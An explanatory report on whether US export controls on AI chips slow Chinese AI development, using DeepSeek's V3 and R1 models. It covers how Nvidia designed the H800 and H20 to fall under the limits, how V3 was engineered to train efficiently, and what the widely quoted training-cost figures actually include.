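# What DeepSeek's efficient models show about US chip controls as a brake on Chinese AI

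## What the chip controls restrict and why computing power matters

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2024 and January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released two language models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. It said V3 cost a few million dollars to train, and it had used chips that the American company Nvidia had weakened to comply with the US rules. Many commentators in both countries concluded that the rules had failed and that good AI does not need huge numbers of advanced chips. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee, Gregory Allen found some merit in the first conclusion but called the second wrong.

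### What developers use chips for

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, meaning the computing power used to build or run models. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so they are hard to restrict. Chips are physical goods, a handful of firms control key steps in making them, and a large project needs thousands of them in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development therefore has a much better chance of doing so by restricting chips than by restricting data or algorithms.

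Developers use compute to run experiments that show which methods work, to carry out the final training run that produces the model they release, and to run the finished model to answer users, which engineers call inference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers handled the first two. They tried each new technique on smaller models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined everything in a single full run. The smaller models could still be large. To test arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, the engineers trained models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

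A chip shortage affects final training runs, experiments and inference differently. The final run happens once per model, and a lab with few chips can let it run for longer or settle for a smaller model. The lab also tests fewer ideas in its experiments. That damage appears later and is harder to see, because outsiders never learn which ideas the lab skipped. Inference needs more computing power as the number of customers grows, so a shortage there does the most harm when a model is popular.

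Training and inference are also no longer clearly separate. Developers train "reasoning" models such as R1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating those attempts is inference, and Zhao and colleagues call its speed a critical bottleneck for this kind of training.

### Estimating the cost of a training run

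A common rule of thumb gives the arithmetic in a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, which means all of them in an ordinary "dense" model but only some in a mixture-of-experts model such as V3. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

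Take an invented model with 10 billion active parameters and a training text of 1 trillion tokens. The run needs 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 42,000 hours over it, so a thousand such chips would finish in under two days. (Engineers would call this 42,000 GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour.)

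Answering users skips the adjustment step and takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If ten million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the hypothetical model needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP daily. At that rate, answering them takes as much compute every thirty days as the whole training run.

The formula is reasonably accurate for real models. Zhao and colleagues report that training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta, takes 2,448 billion operations per token, while the formula gives 2,430 billion. For V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, they report about 250 billion, while the formula gives 222 billion. Much of the difference comes from relating each token to the ones before it, which the formula leaves out.

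Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that a chip's performance also depends on how fast it can move data, not just on how many operations it can do. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units. Zhao and colleagues find that memory access quickly becomes the main limit when a model is writing an answer, because the model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch a great many numbers and do little with each. Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data with one another, matters most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass each other intermediate results.

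These properties have improved at different rates. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Regulators have to choose which of these properties an export rule measures, and Nvidia twice designed a chip to stay within the limits on the properties they chose.

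### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October that year. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences for sales of certain advanced chips to China, with a presumption that it would deny them. It also restricted chipmaking equipment.

A chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, then about to reach the market, scores more than three times the threshold and exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per second.

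The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips without reducing their processing power. According to Allen's government sources, officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the 2017 V100 and had assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that met only one test. Instead, Nvidia modified its existing A100. Its chips contain fuses that let the factory work around manufacturing defects, and the company blew some of them to cut the interconnect speed. It sold the result as the A800. The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100, with links of 400 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues also note a cut to 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models.

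Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The government corrected it in October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the intervening year, but that figure covers all its products, and nobody has published how many A800s and H800s it includes.

### The October 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test (National Law Review, 2023). It kept the processing score, renamed total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

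Density closes an obvious loophole. With a limit on total performance alone, a Chinese buyer could order a larger number of small chips, each under the limit, and combine them into something as powerful as the forbidden ones. The new thresholds for data-center chips worked as follows:

- A chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and so did one with a score of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
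- A weaker group could go to China if the exporter notified the bureau first and the bureau did not object. It covered scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and scores of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2, in both cases below 5.92.

The H800 was now far over the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 and density of 2.9 were just below both limits of the weaker group. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

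| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |

Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists the H100's speeds and memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the same figures for the H20, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the densities.

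The two Chinese versions have opposite weaknesses. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but communicates with other chips at less than half the speed. This hampers large training runs, though clever engineering can reduce the problem. The H20 communicates at full speed but has 85 percent less arithmetic capacity, which engineering cannot restore, so a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the raw arithmetic of one H100. On paper, the H20 is slightly better than the H100 at generating answers, a task usually limited by memory bandwidth. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 could be sold to China without a licence until Washington began requiring one in 2025.

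In 2023 the bureau also tried to stop chips from reaching Chinese companies through other countries. It extended the licence requirement to many more destinations, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever the data center was. It did not yet forbid Chinese companies from renting time on chips owned by foreign firms, and only asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules.

### The official aims

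In the 2022 rule, the bureau cited military and human-rights reasons for restricting China's access to advanced computing for nuclear and other weapons development, intelligence work and surveillance of its citizens. In the 2023 text, it put more emphasis on large AI models, which it expected to improve weapons design and military decision-making. The bureau did not promise in either document that the controls would prevent Chinese companies from building a good chatbot.

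Three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan (2022) described a broader ambition in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

A fixed threshold serves that aim almost automatically. If the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years and the limit for China doesn't change, the ratio between them grows tenfold in under five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips had reached a factor of 23.6, and that changes to US policy under discussion when they wrote would cut it to 3.54. These ratios compare single chips, and a country can make up for weak chips by using more of them if it can obtain them and pay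 for the electricity and networking.

### Three meanings of "brake"

People who argue over whether the controls work as a brake on Chinese AI often have different things in mind.

One version of the claim is that the controls would stop Chinese developers from building advanced models at all. A single good model is enough to refute this, and DeepSeek's V3 did. This version also has the least support in the official texts.

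Another is lengthening the capability lag, the number of months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's performance. Allen judged DeepSeek's models of January 2025 comparable to the best American ones of summer 2024, which implies a lag of roughly half a year. That lag alone doesn't show how much difference the controls made, since without them it might have been three months or zero.

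The lag also differs from the compute gap, which is the ratio between the compute available to American and to Chinese developers. The Washington think tank IFP projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. With sales of the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip cut down for China, the projected ratio fell below four. A wide compute gap can coexist with a short lag because followers have ways to advance that take less compute than leading does. They can read published methods, and they can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Sastry and colleagues had listed progress in algorithms among the limits of compute-based policy in February 2024, ten months before V3.

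The shortage may have encouraged such progress. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving methods after the 2022 controls. The timing is consistent with the controls having caused the shift, but does not prove it.

The last meaning is scale of use, or how many people and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) a country's developers can serve at once. This shows in waiting times, usage limits and prices, not in test scores. Efficient design helps, because halving the active parameters roughly halves the arithmetic per token, but demand can easily grow faster than efficiency. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which matches the daily use of 430 of the chat users in the example above.

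## December 2024: training DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, fourteen months after Washington moved to stop sales of the H800 to China. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s.

Pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on that cluster. Extending the model to long documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours and tuning its answers took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. (The famous $5.6 million is this total at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.)

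DeepSeek had few chips, and the links between them were slower than those in American labs. Each of V3's main techniques reduces arithmetic, memory use or communication, but several reduce one by increasing another. The engineers cut the arithmetic so much that moving data between chips became their hardest problem.

### How good V3 was

DeepSeek compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, and with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores are the percentages of questions or tasks each model got right.

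| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 23.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

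V3 was clearly the best of the four at mathematics. Claude beat it at science and software, and GPT-4o correctly answered many more short questions about obscure facts. Llama was the only other model of the four that anyone could download. V3 beat it by a wide margin at science, mathematics and software, but was only slightly ahead on the factual questions and tied with it on general knowledge.

In *Inside DeepSeek-V3*, an issue of the newsletter Recode China AI, Tony (2025) notes that DeepSeek tuned V3 on answers from its own R1 reasoning model, which probably explains some of V3's lead in mathematics. When users asked V3 what model it was, it sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT. Tony suggests that V3's training text contained a lot of ChatGPT output, which DeepSeek may have bought through OpenAI's paid API or picked up along with other data.

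OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to reasoning models. The technology analyst Kevin Xu, whom Tony quotes, called V3 very good but "not frontier", and said the frontier models were OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. V3 had caught up with the models most people were using, but not with the best that American labs had announced.

### Saving arithmetic with experts

Each layer of an ordinary dense model has a large block of parameters that processes every token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced that block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A small component called the router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the best eight.

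Almost all of the model is therefore unused at any moment. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calculates from the dimensions in V3's published configuration file that the selectable experts, 256 in each layer, together hold about 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters.

A dense model of 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token as V3. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, the same cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed 2.7 years to train it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of V3's design, because a dense model of that size would probably be better than V3. But DeepSeek could not have trained one on that cluster in a reasonable time.

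Inactive parameters still take up memory. At one byte each, the model's parameters fill 671 gigabytes, but an H800 holds only 80, so DeepSeek had to spread the experts over many chips and send tokens to those chips.

Spreading the experts across chips also means that if the router keeps choosing the same few, the chips holding them fall behind and the others have to wait. Developers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which slightly interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek instead used what TechTalks' *Under the hood* (2025) calls "a clever bias mechanism". Each expert gets a small adjustable bonus that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones.

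### Saving memory when the model answers

As a language model writes an answer, it keeps some intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new one. In a long conversation, this store, called the key-value cache, can take up more memory than anything except the parameters.

Zhao and colleagues give the size of the key-value cache for several models. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, and V3 needs 70. The difference comes from the number of layers and how much each one stores. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, the 405B model has 126 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes apiece. V3 has 61 layers and stores only 576 numbers in each. It uses multi-head latent attention, in which the model learns to compress the keys and values into one short vector and keeps only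 that.

In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up 52 gigabytes for Llama and 7 for V3. The smaller cache lets a chip serve more users at once and fetch less from memory for each token it produces.

Reading compressed results takes extra arithmetic, though. Epoch AI estimates that once a conversation passes about 5,000 tokens, V3 uses as much arithmetic to look back at earlier tokens as it does for everything else. For Llama 3 70B, a smaller dense model, that happens only at around 50,000 tokens. The tradeoff works well on an H800, which has plenty of computing power for its memory bandwidth, and less well on the H20, which has little computing power.

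DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. When the model answers users, a small extra module can predict the second token with little compute, and the full model then checks it. Zhao and colleagues report that this prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time and that the model generates answers 1.8 times as fast.

Latent attention and the guessing module mostly make the finished model cheaper or quicker to run, so they explain V3's low prices better than its 2.8 million GPU-hours of training.

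### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

Most labs in 2024 trained with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and the H800 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. But calculations with 8-bit numbers are less accurate. The usual 8-bit format can represent only eight values between 1 and 2, and its range is narrow, so very large numbers overflow and very small ones turn into zero.

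Engineers work around the narrow range by dividing a set of numbers by a common factor so that the largest just fits. But if one number is far larger than the rest, this scaling pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek limited the damage by using small sets. It gave each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters its own factor, so an outlier could distort only the numbers in its own set.

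The H800 also loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products. It keeps only about 13 binary digits of the running total after the leading one, so rounding errors build up in long sums. DeepSeek's code moved the total into more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. The engineers also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention calculation, at higher precision.

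In the trials on the models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit baseline. Each trial covered about a trillion tokens. DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit version of V3, which would have cost more than the original. Nobody knows exactly how much the lower precision hurt V3, though its test scores suggest the effect was small.

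The gain was also smaller than the doubling given in the chip's specifications. AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that developers convert only part of the training to 8 bits.

### Moving data between chips

DeepSeek's cluster had 256 servers, or nodes, with eight chips in each. Chips within a node exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, and a slower network called InfiniBand connects the nodes. The H800's specified NVLink speed of 400 gigabytes per second is the total for both directions, or 200 each way. DeepSeek achieved about 160 each way in practice. Each chip's InfiniBand connection to other nodes carried 50 gigabytes per second.

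The engineers spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight nodes, with four experts on each chip. In every one of the 58 expert layers, a token then goes through these steps:

1. The router picks eight experts, on no more than four nodes.
2. The token's chip sends one copy over InfiniBand to each of those nodes, in 8-bit numbers to halve the traffic.
3. NVLink passes the copy on to the chips in that node that hold the chosen experts.
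4. The experts do their calculations, and the results travel back in 16-bit numbers for the original chip to add together.

Training then repeats the whole exchange in reverse to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Epoch AI estimated how long communication could take without any precautions. A token at this stage consists of 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, so sending it to eight experts in each of 58 layers means transferring 6.7 megabytes. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 10^20 bytes, which 2,048 connections of 50 gigabytes per second would need 11 days to carry one way. Epoch AI reckoned that with the return trip and the backward pass included, communication alone could easily take longer than the entire run did.

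DeepSeek's engineers estimated that the chips needed roughly as much time to communicate with each other as to compute. If the chips had alternated between the two, their computing units would have been idle about half the time, and training would have taken nearly twice as long.

The four-node limit reduces traffic over InfiniBand, the slowest part of a token's route to its experts. Without the limit, eight experts chosen at random would fall on about five of the eight nodes on average, and sometimes on all eight. Sending one copy per node instead of one per expert therefore saves about a third of the InfiniBand traffic, and the limit cuts the remainder by roughly a quarter. To apply it, the router adds up the scores of the two best experts on each node, keeps the four nodes with the highest sums, and chooses only among the experts there. This restriction means a token occasionally misses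 an expert that would have suited it better.

NVLink can keep up with this because it is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand. In the time one copy takes to arrive at a node, NVLink can deliver it to about three chips. With eight experts on four nodes, it needs to reach only two chips per node on average. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token without adding traffic between nodes.

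DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor units, or 15 percent, to manage this forwarding. These units passed data between the two networks, added up results and converted number formats. DeepSeek wrote its own code for this because standard software would have tied up more of the chip. Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job.

Last, DeepSeek scheduled the transfers to run while the chips were calculating. It divided V3's layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The training text moves through the stages in small batches, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to adjust the parameters. In a simple pipeline, the later stages are idle until the first batch reaches them, and each chip stops whenever its data is in transit.

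DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline at once, so a chip usually has two batches to process, one moving forwards and the other backwards. While the chip calculates for one batch, its 20 reserved units send and receive the other's tokens. Each chip has to hold two copies of its parameters for this. The chips had enough memory because DeepSeek had spread the experts across so many of them.

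Overlapping communication between chips with computation worked well. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent about 2.1 seconds waiting for the pipeline to fill or empty.

Interconnect bandwidth still limits how fast V3 can answer. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which needs less arithmetic than a dense model but benefits more from fast links. Zhao and colleagues calculate that over connections of 50 gigabytes per second, it could write at most 67 tokens per second for one user, even if the calculations took no extra time. The theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second on a newer Nvidia system that joins 72 chips with links of 900 gigabytes per second.

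### Are the reported GPU-hours credible?

Many people doubted that 2.8 million GPU-hours were enough. The formula from the previous section makes it possible to check. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls it the standard approximation. For V3's pretraining it gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 2.664 million GPU-hours equal 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is a utilization, as engineers call it, of 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion.

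Other labs get similar results. Meta measured 38 to 43 percent while training Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent when estimating other companies' training costs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for a recent run on Nvidia's much newer B300 chips. V3's figure is towards the upper end of this range but not suspicious.

DeepSeek's use of the chips was also less efficient than it looks. It did much of the work in 8 bits, for which Nvidia lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on the H100, and the H800 has the same computing power. V3 reached only 17 percent of that peak. Epoch AI arrived at 23 percent because it assumed a slower version of the card than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. It concluded that the real question was why the run had been so expensive, and attributed this to the difficulty of moving tokens between the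 model's experts.

DeepSeek's later measurements also fit its account. Zhao and colleagues recorded 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. They also measured 385 trillion operations per second per chip, or 39 percent of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the simple formula's 340 trillion because it includes the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another. These measurements also come from DeepSeek, so they show that its account is consistent but don't independently confirm it.

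If DeepSeek had used five times as many GPU-hours as it reported, with the same model and the same text, its chips would have run at 7 percent of their peak. That is hard to believe, given that its engineers rewrote Nvidia's communication code. It could also have trained on more text than it reported. Outsiders can't check this directly, because the published files show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. Five times the reported amount would be 74 trillion tokens, about twice the 36 trillion that *UberWeb* lists for Qwen3, a later family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A small understatement can't be ruled out, but a large one is very unlikely, and Epoch AI found no evidence of either.

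The check says nothing about experiments, failed runs or the cost of the chips, because DeepSeek did not include them in the 2.788 million.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Commentators often compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, according to the model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Tony, like many others, calculated that this was 11 times V3's total and said that V3 was the better model.

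The ratio is correct, but it reflects the amount of arithmetic in each training run, not how much work each chip did per hour. Meta reports a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Spread over 30.84 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, almost exactly the same as V3. The two models trained on about the same amount of text, but Llama needed between 11 and 12 times as much arithmetic because it uses 405 billion parameters for each token, while V3 uses 37 billion.

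So the comparison is mostly between a dense and a mixture-of-experts model, and any competent mixture-of-experts model would have done well in it. Google had shown this years earlier with GLaM, which had 1.2 trillion parameters and used about 97 billion per token. Tony notes that training GLaM took a third of the energy needed to train OpenAI's dense GPT-3. Meta itself switched to a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 4 in 2025.

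A fairer comparison is with a similar model from a lab that could buy any chip. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, according to Nvidia's *GPT-OSS-120B*. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss*, reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, three quarters of V3's total, for a much smaller model. The two figures may not cover the same stages of training, and OpenAI does not publish the number of training tokens, so we can't tell from them which lab was more efficient. But they do show that a few million GPU-hours was a normal amount for a good mixture-of-experts model.

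Part of V3's advantage reflects a real difference in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI compares V3 with Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute to train and did much worse on benchmarks. Total compute is measured in the same unit for dense and sparse models, so the two can be compared directly. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's newer architecture and perhaps to better data. Llama 3 70B was also older, so DeepSeek could use research published in the meantime.

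### What was new, and what the H800 made necessary

V3's architecture was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough", according to Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Its main parts drew on earlier work, and most of them would be just as useful on chips unaffected by export rules.

| Technique | Earlier work | Reason to use it on an H100 too? |
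|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Google's GShard (2020) and GLaM; Mixtral (2024) | Yes |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Microsoft paper (2023); Nvidia software | Yes |
| Predicting an extra token | Meta paper (2024) | Yes |
| Balancing experts without a penalty | New | Yes |
| Limit on nodes per token | Similar limit in DeepSeek-V2 | Yes |
| DualPipe and custom communication code | New | Yes, though less urgent |
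| Not splitting matrices between chips | Open to any lab | Much less |

The new parts were mostly engineering. For example, Microsoft's researchers had proposed 8-bit training in 2023, but Zhao and colleagues say that no open large model had used it before V3. DeepSeek put a lot of effort into making it work at that scale. Tony cites an estimate that active parameters times tokens per GPU-hour rose by about 60 percent in the six months between DeepSeek's previous model, V2, and V3, both trained on H800s. The increase reflects better use of the same chips rather than a sparser design, because the measure counts only active parameters.

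Closed American labs may have had equivalents of all this. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency. The estimate is rough because the labs do not publish their methods, so Epoch based it on how V3 compared with their models.

Lambert's description of the custom communication code as a way to make up for the H800's slower links is only partly right. Nvidia had slowed NVLink, which connects chips within a node, but V3's worst bottleneck was between nodes, where DeepSeek's network was as fast as the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Both carried 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each chip. An American lab training V3 on H100s over such a network would have run into much the same problem and wanted much the same solution.

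The weakened NVLink had more effect on how DeepSeek divided the model among chips. Meta split each large matrix in Llama over the eight chips of a server, a method called tensor parallelism. The chips then have to combine partial results several times in every layer, which is practical only over very fast links. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because of the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. It had to save memory in other ways to fit each piece of the model on a single chip.

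The 2022 rule slowed the connection between chips, which DeepSeek could largely design around. V3 is good evidence that this was a weak restriction for a lab with excellent engineers. It is not evidence about chips with less computing power, such as the H20, because V3's designers had the H100's full computing power to work with.

DeepSeek was also limited in how many chips it could use. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over two thousand. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for its largest Llama. With 16,000 H800s and the same efficiency, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in a week, or spent the same 54 days on a run eight times as large.

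## What the $5.6 million and $294,000 figures cover

V3's reported GPU-hours are credible, but most people first heard of them as a sum of money. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2 each:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the model to long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
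| Post-training (tuning its answers) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek probably never paid this rent. It mostly runs its own data centers, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). The $2 hourly rate is an estimate of what the chips would have cost to rent. Market rent normally has to cover the owner's chips, buildings and electricity, so the total includes a share of those costs for the hours V3 used. The rate is also reasonable, since Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar estimates. That range would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

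DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part matters.) The total does include post-training, although Allen told Congress it didn't. Post-training cost little, perhaps partly because DeepSeek could tune V3 on answers from one of its R1 reasoning models. The table has no entry for training the R1 model.

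### How V3's training bill became the price of R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the accompanying paper gave no training cost. V3's cost was the only figure available, and people soon attached it to R1 or to DeepSeek's work as a whole. Epoch AI observed that public discussion of R1 often confused its pretraining, which it shared with V3, with the reinforcement learning that followed.

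By the end of the month, Patel and colleagues were calling "$6M" the main headline of the week's frenzy. They compared it to presenting one item on a product's parts list as the cost of the whole product. Allen objected to a comparison of DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms spend developing models.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of its value. Investors had mistaken the cost of one training run for the cost of competing with American labs. CTV News reports that they feared Nvidia and other AI leaders could lose their dominance.

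### What the $294,000 bought

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplementary material gave R1's training cost for the first time. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), divides the cost into three parts, again at $2 per GPU-hour.

Of the $294,000, the largest part, $202,000, paid for a preliminary model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from V3 Base, which is V3 before its answers were tuned, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

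DeepSeek then spent 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, producing example answers. The last $82,000 paid for training R1 on such examples and with two further rounds of reinforcement learning, which took roughly 80 hours on the same 512 chips. (DeepSeek also gives the time as "about 4 days", and four full days would add $16,000.) R1 scored 79.8 percent on the competition problems, hardly better than R1-Zero and close to the 79.2 percent that OpenAI's o1 had scored. R1 was far better than R1-Zero at everyday requests, scoring 87.6 to R1-Zero's 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another AI model judges general answers.

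R1's training depended on V3 Base, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right. V3 Base correctly answered about one competition problem in six. It cost $5.566 million to create. Adding the widely quoted $294,000, which is only 5 percent of the total, brings the cost of R1's final training to about $5.86 million.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Other outlets were less careful. CTV News reported the $294,000 as the cost of training R1, then quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had said that "foundational model training" cost much more than $100 million. DeepSeek's equivalent is V3's pretraining. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* described the $294,000 as lower than previous estimates, as if it replaced them. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model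 training costs pour cold water* used the figure to dismiss a projection by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion.

The $294,000 also leaves out some of the work on R1. The breakdown has no entry for DeepSeek's first trials of its methods, which used a 30-billion-parameter model and older A100 chips, or for the six smaller models it trained on R1's answers.

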